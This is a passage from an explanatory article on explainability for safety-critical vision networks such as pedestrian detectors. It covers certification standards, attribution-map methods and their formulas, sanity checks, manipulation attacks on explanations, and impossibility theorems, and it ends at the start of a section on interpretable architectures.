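# Post-Hoc and Ante-Hoc Explainability in Safety-Critical Perception Networks: Accuracy Cost and Verifiable Transparency

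## Perception networks, safety evidence and the two kinds of explanation

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into objects, positions or labels that another system acts on. Carmakers use these networks to find pedestrians, aircraft developers are building them to locate runways, and radiology software uses them to mark possible tumours. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's outputs fit a large collection of labelled images. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a pedestrian, and engineers cannot read any meaning from the finished parameters. If the network misses someone at a crossing, its developers can confirm the miss but often cannot explain it.

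Researchers have responded to this opacity in two ways. In post-hoc explainability, a separate method explains the network's behaviour after training. In ante-hoc explainability, also called interpretability by design, designers build interpretability into the architecture or the training, so that the explanation is part of the computation. The difference matters to safety engineers because they have to convince someone else, usually a regulator or an assessor, that a system is acceptably safe. They disagree about whether built-in interpretability makes that easier, and about how much it reduces accuracy and increases labour.

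### From camera image to bounding box

A pedestrian detector illustrates all the parts of a perception network. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Oldenburg, starts from a common detector design. The detector takes a single colour image and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each meant to enclose one person.

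The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The backbone, the large first part of the network, turns this grid into a coarser one through many layers of arithmetic. Each position in the coarser grid has a latent representation, which is a vector of internal features the backbone computes for the patch of image around that position. In Feifel's design, the coarser grid has a quarter of the image's width and height, so an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels yields 512 by 256 positions, or about 131,000 vectors.

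The head, the small last part of the network, turns each vector into a few numbers. One is a confidence between 0 and 1 that the centre of a pedestrian lies at that position. The others give the size of the box and a small correction to its centre, because the grid is too coarse to locate the centre precisely.

Ordinary software then discards every position whose confidence falls below a chosen value, the confidence threshold, and removes boxes that overlap heavily with a more confident one. The remaining boxes go to the software that plans braking and steering. A high threshold discards real people to whom the head gave low confidence, while a low one lets through boxes around nobody, which Feifel calls ghost detections. A car that brakes hard for a ghost detection endangers the traffic behind it.

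To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A detection counts as correct if the area that the two boxes share is more than half of the area that they cover together. A pedestrian without a matching detection is a miss, and a detection without a matching pedestrian is a false alarm. Since the threshold trades one error against the other, a single miss rate means little unless the number of false alarms comes with it. The usual benchmark figure therefore summarises several operating points. It is the log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms:

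$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \log \text{MR}_f\right)$$

Here F is a set of permitted false-alarm rates, from one per hundred images to one per image, and MR_f is the miss rate when the detector produces false alarms at rate f. Lower values are better. Averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean, so miss rates of 4, 8 and 16 percent average to 8 percent, where the ordinary mean would be 9.3 percent. Halving the miss rate at one operating point improves the score by the same factor whether it falls from 40 to 20 percent or from 4 to 2 percent.

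On CityPersons, a widely used set of street scenes, the detectors in Feifel's comparison score between 12.0 and 8.7 percent. Those figures cover only the benchmark's "reasonable" subset, which excludes pedestrians 50 pixels tall or less and those with more than 35 percent of their body hidden. The metric weights the remaining pedestrians equally, so a person stepping off the kerb in front of the car counts as much as a person on a distant bench. Feifel therefore argues for separate scores by distance. When a later design loses "one point of accuracy", that figure alone does not show which people the detector now misses.

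### What post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations explain

The best-known post-hoc explanation of a detector is an attribution map, an image that scores each pixel or region by its supposed influence on an output. To make one, an engineer picks one of the trained network's detections and runs a second procedure that colours the image, perhaps brightest around a pedestrian's legs. Another kind of post-hoc method fits a simpler model that imitates the network near one input. The great practical attraction of both is that they leave the network unchanged, so developers can train for accuracy alone and explain later.

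An ante-hoc design changes the network. For example, the detector's head might compare each latent representation with a few prototypes and compute its confidence from the similarities. Prototypes are learned reference vectors, often tied to a patch from a training image. Someone who wants to know why the detector placed a box can then look up which prototype matched and how closely.

Ante-hoc designs rarely make the whole network interpretable. Feifel considers interpretability in every layer infeasible and unnecessary, and concentrates on the final reasoning and the representations that feed it. The backbone, where most of the computation happens, remains an ordinary trained network. Much of the argument about ante-hoc explainability is over whether an interpretable final step is worth much when the backbone is not interpretable.

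Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to raise its confidence wherever it finds the stripes of a zebra crossing. An attribution map that highlights the pedestrian's legs would be unfaithful, even though it would look more sensible than one that correctly highlights the stripes. A map's plausibility is therefore poor evidence of its faithfulness.

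Definitions in the field differ on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model. Feifel adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of interpretability as the ability to present something to a person in understandable terms, which an unfaithful map could satisfy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, and the word "reliable" rules such a map out. Ante-hoc designs have an advantage here, since a similarity score that the head actually uses is faithful to the head by construction. But even though the head does compare a vector with prototype 3, the claim that prototype 3 means "leg" is a hypothesis about the backbone and can be false.

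### Why a good test score is not enough

The first difficulty is rare inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation's target for large transport aircraft of no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show by testing alone that a system meets the target, a developer would need about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of flight. The target applies to the whole aircraft rather than to one network, and backup systems reduce the reliability the network must achieve by itself, but testing alone still leaves a large gap.

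More data of the same kind does not close that gap, because it may still lack the inputs that matter. EASA asks for evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which the system may work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide that range into small boxes and check the data in each. With ten intervals per condition, three conditions such as distance, glare and rain make a thousand boxes, and ten conditions make ten billion. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space.

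Small changes to an image can matter as much as unusual scenes. Feifel shows a street image in which a state-of-the-art detector finds the pedestrian directly in front of the car. With salt-and-pepper noise added (scattered black and white pixels, such as a faulty sensor might produce), the detector no longer finds that pedestrian, though a person still sees them at once. One example can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that people can't reliably judge by eye which images are similar enough for a detector's test score to apply.

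A second reason for distrust is that a network can score well by exploiting accidental correlations. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the network can use the pavement as a clue, and that clue will still work on test images from the same cities. Valentin and colleagues note that test data alone do not readily distinguish a network that has learned a general mechanism from one that relies on a coincidence. Average scores can also hide errors that mainly affect particular groups of people. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods for driving, cites evidence that detectors miss children and people with darker skin more often than others. More careful testing can find that disparity, but only if someone has labelled the test data by age and skin tone.

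Explanations seem to offer something that test scores cannot. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares them to structural inspection, in which an inspector looks at the girders of a bridge and does not rely only on the fact that it has stood so far. The comparison is good, but it assumes that the inspector is looking at the actual girders, so it applies to networks only when the explanation is faithful.

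The third difficulty is that nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values that covers a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child behind a parked car and a person in a wheelchair, but excludes a figure on a poster. A requirement for a brake controller, by contrast, can specify a pressure and a time limit, and a tester can check both. In place of a definition, engineers use thousands of labelled images. These show what the labellers counted as a pedestrian in those images, but do not determine what counts as one in any other image. Engineers can still write higher-level requirements, such as a maximum miss rate within 30 metres, but they cannot break "detect pedestrians" down into smaller written steps and check the network against each of them.

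### What the standards and the law ask for

Safety engineers organize their evidence into a safety argument, also called an assurance case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety. A top-level claim, such as "pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate", is supported by narrower claims, which are in turn supported by test results, analyses and design records. Explanations can be part of this evidence, but whether they are required depends on the industry. The established software and vehicle standards do not require them, EASA's guidance does but is not yet binding, and the EU's AI Act imposes a looser transparency duty whose dates have just changed.

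DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, relies on a disciplined development process. Engineers divide high-level requirements into low-level ones, write code from these, and record the links in both directions. An auditor can then trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any line of code to the requirement that justifies it. Testing is only part of the evidence, since it cannot show the absence of errors. A trained network breaks this traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to the weights, which play the role of source code although no requirement specifies any of them. The paper also connects the problem to a loss of determinism. This is less persuasive, because a network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same image, even though the link between the requirement and the weights is statistical.

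DO-178C does not require software to be explainable, and conventional code hardly needed such a requirement because engineers can read it line by line. The standard is indirectly relevant to ante-hoc design because engineers may again have something to trace requirements to if parts of a network have functions that a person can name. Feifel attempts this with prototypes. The European standards body EUROCAE is preparing a dedicated aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, targeted for December 2026.

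Two older standards for road vehicles cover different sources of risk, and the distinction matters for perception. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a memory fault or a software bug. A detector that executes every instruction correctly but draws no box around the person ahead has not malfunctioned in this sense. That case falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), which covers risk from functional insufficiencies, or weaknesses in a system that works as built. Feifel, following SOTIF, describes an insufficiency as having no effect until a triggering condition exposes it and causes an error, which may then lead to a failure of the vehicle. In the noisy street image, poor robustness is the insufficiency, the noise is the triggering condition, the missing box is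 the error, and a car that keeps driving is the failure.

Feifel adds lack of interpretability to the list of insufficiencies, which would bring explainability directly under SOTIF. That seems doubtful, because opacity stops engineers from finding and removing the cause of missed detections but does not itself make a detector overlook people. Feifel also acknowledges that existing safety standards do not require a neural network to be interpretable. SOTIF does not specify how good a perception network must be, either. It calls for quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that it does not define the criteria for AI functions.

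The newest of the road-vehicle documents, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both older standards to systems that use AI. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a form that precedes a full international standard. ISO has marked it for revision since 10 February 2026, but it remains in force. In the introduction, ISO explains that the range of uses and the pace of change make detailed requirements on process or product impossible, so it relies instead on an assurance argument that each project builds for itself. An interpretable architecture can be evidence in such an argument, but neither the introduction nor the stated scope requires one.

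EASA goes further in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, calling explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. It pairs explainability with learning assurance, the planned activities by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network generalises and is robust enough. Under the explainability objectives, an applicant should list the people other than end users who need explanations, such as engineers, certification staff and accident investigators (EXP-01), state what each group needs (EXP-02), document the methods that will meet those needs (EXP-03), and give the system a way to indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04).

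None of these objectives requires an ante-hoc design. EASA's examples of suitable methods for image networks include saliency maps (also called attribution maps) and visualisations of what individual filters in a trained network respond to. All its examples are post-hoc, and EASA presents them only as illustrations. The agency also treats explanation as an addition to learning assurance, not a replacement for it, because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the network's performance. Valentin and colleagues interpret the guidance as calling for monitoring of the network's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs, and they build such a monitor for a runway-landing network.

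The concept paper is not law, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance. At first, the agency will not accept machine learning at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft software, however well it is explained. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation with little or no human involvement; comments closed on 12 August 2026. EASA is developing formal rules separately, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, but the overview that EASA (2026) gave to aviation authorities in September lists only the first.

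That first proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It does not specify an explanation method, so it does not require prototypes. Clear instructions, declared limits and a meaningful confidence score might meet much of the requirement.

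The duty also does not yet apply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, the new date for high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, including a network that marks tumours. For aircraft, the Act amends aviation law through its Article 108 and leaves EASA to write the detailed rules. Cars fall under a similar arrangement through the type-approval regulations. The form of the transparency duty for a pedestrian detector or a runway network will therefore depend on the rules for its sector.

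### Three meanings of "verifiable transparency"

Advocates of interpretable architectures often promise verifiable transparency. The term can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Transparency is verifiable in the weakest sense when a person can inspect the network's reasoning. For example, an assessor sees that the detection head matched a patch to a stored image of a leg, and judges whether that is a good reason to draw a box. This check relies on human judgement and covers only a sample, since nobody can look at every detection. It also depends on the assessor reading the display correctly, and two patches that look alike to a person may be close in the latent space for another reason, such as colour or blur.

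A more demanding sense requires a proof that the explanation matches the computation. Such a proof might establish that certain facts about an image are sufficient for the network's output, so that changing anything else could not alter the result. Logicians call this kind of explanation abductive. The proof removes doubt about faithfulness for that input, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is short enough to read or that the reason is a good one. For example, a sound proof could show that the zebra stripes alone suffice for the output "pedestrian", which would be grounds for rejecting the detector.

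The third sense is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network's reasoning. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* recounts how researchers applied a solver called Reluplex to early ACAS Xu networks to prove ten properties about avoidance. The networks were as opaque as any other, but the proofs were possible because the networks were small and took in a few physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer could therefore write down precisely which situations a property covered.

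Safety properties are harder to define for camera images. "For every image that contains a pedestrian, the detector draws a box" has the form of a safety property, but no one can define the set of images it covers, for the same reason that no one can write a specification for "pedestrian". Verifiers can define smaller sets, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small change in each pixel. A proof over that set applies only to slight variations of that photograph, not to other street scenes. An interpretable architecture could help with formal verification if engineers could use its named parts to state more useful properties, such as "whenever a head and a torso are present, the confidence exceeds the threshold". The proof would then be only as good as the network's detection of heads and torsos, which depends on the backbone.

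## Attribution maps: how they are computed and how they fail as safety evidence

An attribution map is usually the easiest explanation to obtain for a perception network, since the software needs little more than a trained model and an image. Its value in a safety argument depends on what its scores measure, which differs between methods.

### How the main methods score an image

The simplest score is the gradient. Let S(x) be one output of the network, such as its confidence that a pedestrian is at a given position, for an image x with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The score of pixel i is

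$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient map scores each pixel by the rate at which the network's confidence would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the scores of all pixels. The maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

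A gradient can miss an input that matters a great deal. Once a network has enough evidence for a pedestrian, more of the same evidence may leave the confidence unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. Integrated gradients deal with this saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often an all-black one, to the actual image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

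These scores sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

A toy detector with two inputs is enough to make the methods disagree. Let h be the evidence for a head and p the evidence for a pavement, each between 0 and 1, and let the confidence be

$$S = 1.6\,\min(h,\,0.5) + 0.1\,p$$

With h = 1 and p = 1, the confidence is 0.9. The head evidence is saturated, so its gradient is 0, while the pavement's gradient is 0.1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros give the head 0.8 and the pavement 0.1, which reverses the ranking. Both calculations are correct. The gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to this image, and the integrated gradients measure how each input contributes to the difference in confidence between this image and a blank one. If the engineer sets the baseline to 0.5 for both inputs,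 integrated gradients give the head 0 and the pavement 0.05, so the pavement ranks higher again.

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of a backbone produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. If A_k(u) is the value of feature map k at position u, and there are n positions, Grad-CAM computes

$$M(u) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(u)\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u)}$$

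The weight w_k is the average effect of feature map k on the output, so the Grad-CAM map is bright where features that raise the output are active. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, calls Grad-CAM a milestone because it works on most convolutional networks without modification.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior. They change the image and record what happens to the output. LIME divides the image into patches of similar appearance, called superpixels, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the patches still visible. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the contribution of patch i over every possible selection T of the other patches:

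$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|N|-|T|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all patches and v(T) is the network's output when only the patches in T are visible. With 50 patches, each score is an average over more than 500 trillion selections, so software such as KernelSHAP estimates it from a sample of them.

The averaging can credit an input that played no part in the decision. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a rule for scoring film reviews. The rule returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review with both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9, and "nice" does not affect that score. The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice"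 ranks above "very" because the average includes what the rule would have returned with other words missing. A method that looks for a small set of words sufficient for the score would pick "very" and "good". Someone investigating a single accident would probably want the sufficient set, and some methods can prove that a set of pixels is sufficient.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or the meaning of a "missing" input, and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer who can choose freely among methods and baselines can therefore choose the most reassuring map. Their proposed ten-item reporting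 checklist would make that choice visible, but an assessor would still have to decide whether it suited the question.

### Randomisation checks

A faithful map has to depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

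Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, but the shape of the bird in the test image stayed visible even after many layers had been randomised. Someone judging by eye could therefore have accepted a randomised network's map as an explanation of the trained network.

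Later work has made the conclusions about individual methods less certain. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary images, in which edges and relevant objects often coincide. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used composite images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed.

For object detectors, the choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four gradient-based methods on three detectors and scored how strongly the maps reacted to randomised weights. All four methods scored the maximum of 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 points on SSD. On the older Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 point, partly because the network's structure produced a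 checkerboard pattern in the maps. The scores come from visual inspection of only 15 detections, so the exact ranking should carry little weight. They are still evidence against citing a method's success on one network as support for using it on another.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the check to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classifier was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, while SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75. SmoothGrad had been better at locating the diseased spots, yet its maps depended less on what the classifier had learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two fully randomised networks, although the order of importance was largely different. Both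 methods derive their patches from the image, so randomising the weights does not change the patch outlines.

The same map can pass or fail a randomisation test depending on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of a medical-image classifier, one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomised counterpart, which looks like a clear failure. But the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, almost exactly the level of chance, which looks like a pass. A developer who reports a pass should therefore say which measure produced it. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, not that it identifies the right cause.

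Engineers can test a map more directly by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the output falls. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, calls this test suspect too, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to the holes. The audit also cites evidence that scores from such tests are too fragile to rank attribution methods reliably.

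### Changing the map without changing the output

A map can also change when nothing about the decision does. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took an image x and an unrelated target map T, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$\|E(x') - T\|^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x') - S(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the network's outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them. The search took a few thousand small steps per image. The researchers ran it on 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for each of six attribution methods, including gradients and integrated gradients. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals and the network classified them the same way, but their maps closely resembled the targets. In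 one case, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat.

Geometry explains how a gradient map can change while the network's output stays the same. All images with the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a lot without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in a normalised gradient map is at most the maximum curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. They also propose computing the map on a copy of the network with smoother activation functions, which restored the original maps and made new attacks much harder, though not impossible.

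Networks that label every pixel have the same weakness. In *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, Gipiškis (2025) altered an aerial image so that the attribution map for vegetation turned into one for a person.

A street scene is unlikely to contain a perturbation optimised against an attribution method, so these attacks are weak evidence of how often maps go wrong in ordinary use. They matter more where the party supplying the map wants a particular verdict. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a developer can manipulate maps by training the model itself. Real images occupy a thin region of the space of all pixel combinations. A developer can keep the network's outputs the same within that region while choosing almost freely how they change in directions leading out of it, and gradients depend on those directions. An assessor who tested such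 a network on real images would find nothing wrong with its accuracy, but the maps would show whatever the developer had chosen.

### Impossibility theorems

Suppose that nobody has tampered with anything, and a hospital wants to know whether its tumour detector relies on a watermark in the X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a statistical test in which the user sees only the attribution scores. Sensitivity is the probability of catching a network that does react to the watermark, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that does not, each calculated for the least favourable network of its kind. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete, in the sense given above, and linear. Linear means that if a network merely adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on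 its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions, and for all such methods

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches the same total, with 0.5 for each.

The proof works because completeness makes the scores depend on the network's output for a baseline, which may be very different from the X-ray. For any behaviour near the X-ray and any score, one can construct a network that has both by changing its function only at some distance from the X-ray. A network that uses the watermark and one that ignores it can therefore receive identical scores. The construction needs only piecewise linear functions, which ordinary networks can represent.

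A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave that badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They changed individual inputs to measure how the output responded, then checked whether the attributions predicted the response. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against attribution maps than they seem, because the features tested were single pixels and people read maps by region. The theorem, however, also extends to groups of features.

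The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliably show whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. Removing a watermark is too large a change for that result to apply. The paper instead recommends editing the feature in question, running the network again, and repeating this many times. This takes more computation and requires the engineer to know which feature to suspect.

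Two other results concern correlated inputs, which matter for images because neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Training can produce two equally good models that each rely more on a different one of two correlated features, so a single ranking that orders every pair can't be faithful to both models. Developers should therefore expect a detector's attribution map to change when they retrain it, even if its test score stays the same.

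These failures also occur with simple functions. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses data generated by simple logical rules, so the necessary inputs are known. Every method it analysed misses some of these inputs in some scenarios.

### Explaining a pedestrian that the detector missed

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which produce one score per category. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector's output also involves a location, a confidence and the software that filters the boxes, so it is less obvious which number to explain. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that Grad-CAM, when applied to a single detection by YOLOv3, highlighted every object of a similar category in the image. If two pedestrians were at a crossing, such a map could not explain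 why the detector had boxed one of them.

A missed pedestrian is harder still, since the final output contains no box to explain. The method of Petsiuk and colleagues, called D-RISE, lets the engineer supply the missing box. The software then hides random parts of the image, typically about half of it at a time, and runs the detector on thousands of these masked versions. For each version it finds the candidate box most similar to the engineer's, where similarity is the product of three factors:

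$$s = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \cos(P_t, P_j)\cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the overlap between the target box and the candidate, the same ratio that decides whether a detection counts as correct. The second is the similarity between their category probabilities, and the third is the detector's confidence that the candidate contains any object, if the detector computes one. The final map is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by the best similarity it achieved. Regions score highly if they tend to be visible when the detector produces a close match to the target. In one example, the detector missed a backpack, and the map highlighted the backpack's straps.

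Many detectors compute a low confidence for a missed object before the threshold removes it. Gradient methods can start from that value, so Petsiuk and colleagues go too far when they say that these methods have no starting point and cannot explain a miss. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, explains a miss using the candidate box closest to the missed object. In one of its examples, the map clearly highlights the tank and throttle of a motorcycle to which the detector had given a confidence of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The pedestrian detector described earlier computes a confidence at each of its 131,000 grid positions, so an engineer could explain the value at the missed person's position in the same way.

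Either way, computing the map requires knowing where the missed pedestrian was, so maps of missed objects are useful in the laboratory but cannot be used to warn a moving car. Warnings require a separate monitor. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) found that a detector's internal feature maps often still respond at the position of a missed traffic sign, and trained a second classifier to recognise that response. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor for driving detectors on the simpler task of predicting whether the current frame contains any missed object.

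Interpreting an attribution map of a missed detection is also risky. Petsiuk and colleagues take the highlighted straps as a hint that the network had learned the relevant features and that a later step failed. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) applied a similar interpretation to a network that searches radio data for signs of alien technology. The Grad-CAM maps seemed to follow the missed signals, but a statistical test was inconclusive. In two of three groups of misses, erasing the most highlighted regions raised the detection score more than erasing random ones. The network was responding to those regions, but possibly as evidence against a detection.

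Engineers can often find the failed step without an attribution map. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces a missed object to the step in the detector that lost it. The detector may never have proposed a box there, or may have shifted a good box off the object. The classifier may have mistaken the object for background or another category. The filtering software may have deleted a good box in favour of a more confident but badly placed one. Errors that looked like poor localisation from the outside came mainly from the classifier. The typical causes also differed between benchmark images and images from robots, so a diagnosis made on a benchmark may not hold on the road.

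Whether the detector found or missed the object, all attribution maps show which part of the image influenced the output but not what the network recognised there. Nguyen and colleagues note that a bright region does not indicate whether the network has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". If a map highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have recognised legs, or it may have responded to two dark vertical stripes. In the second case, it could mistake a pair of bollards for a pedestrian.

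### What maps have found, and what they can support

Attribution maps have proved useful in development, although critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object to explaining black boxes at all in high-stakes decisions. The maps do not reduce a network's accuracy, and an engineer can apply them to a network that somebody else built. The best-known success involved PASCAL VOC, a widely used image collection. Researchers grouped the maps from a trained classifier, an older kind that was not a neural network, by similarity and found that it relied on a watermark in the photographs for one group. Test scores had not revealed this, because the test images had the watermark too.

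Attribution maps have led to similar findings for object detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for all detected sinks, noticed high scores above the box, and realised that the detector was using the tap, which the labellers had left outside the box. They also planted a fault by adding a blue dot to the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training data. When they later moved the dot, the detector reported hydrants where there were none, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. Because the researchers knew what to look for, this shows that a map can display such a fault, but not that an engineer who didn't suspect it would notice. *Det-LIME* (2026) makes a separate map for each detected seal in wildlife images and uses the maps to examine false alarms. It warns that a map centred away from the animal is not necessarily a failed explanation, since the detector may really be using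 the surroundings.

Better evidence on unsuspecting users comes from counterfactual explanations, a different post-hoc method that shows a small, meaningful edit to an image that would change the output. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports a study of a classifier that judged whether a car could turn right. Its hidden flaw was that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced it. None of the 20 participants without explanations discovered the flaw, while 65 percent of the 20 who saw counterfactuals did. The study had no group that used attribution maps, so its results don't show which method works better. They do suggest that post-hoc explanations other than heatmaps can be useful, particularly when the explanation is an edited image that the engineer can run through the network.

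These successes support using maps to look for faults. If a map suggests that a detector relies on zebra-crossing stripes, an engineer can erase the stripes from a hundred images and count how many previously detected pedestrians the detector now misses. That count belongs in the safety argument and remains valid even if the map was unfaithful. Maps can also suggest which scenes to collect next, or which explanation of an incident to test first. In these uses, a misleading map wastes some time, and a missed fault leaves the developer no worse informed than before, provided that nobody treats the search as evidence that the detector has no faults.

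An unremarkable map gives no such backing for concluding that the detector is sound. A hundred maps with bright pedestrians and dark backgrounds do not establish that the detector ignores the background, because a detector can depend strongly on a region that scores zero. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide evidence that a driving system works without personally identifying features. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out drawing this kind of conclusion from integrated gradients or Shapley values unless the developer can justify further assumptions about the network. Blurring the faces and measuring the miss rate again would provide far stronger evidence.

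## The argument for building interpretability into the architecture

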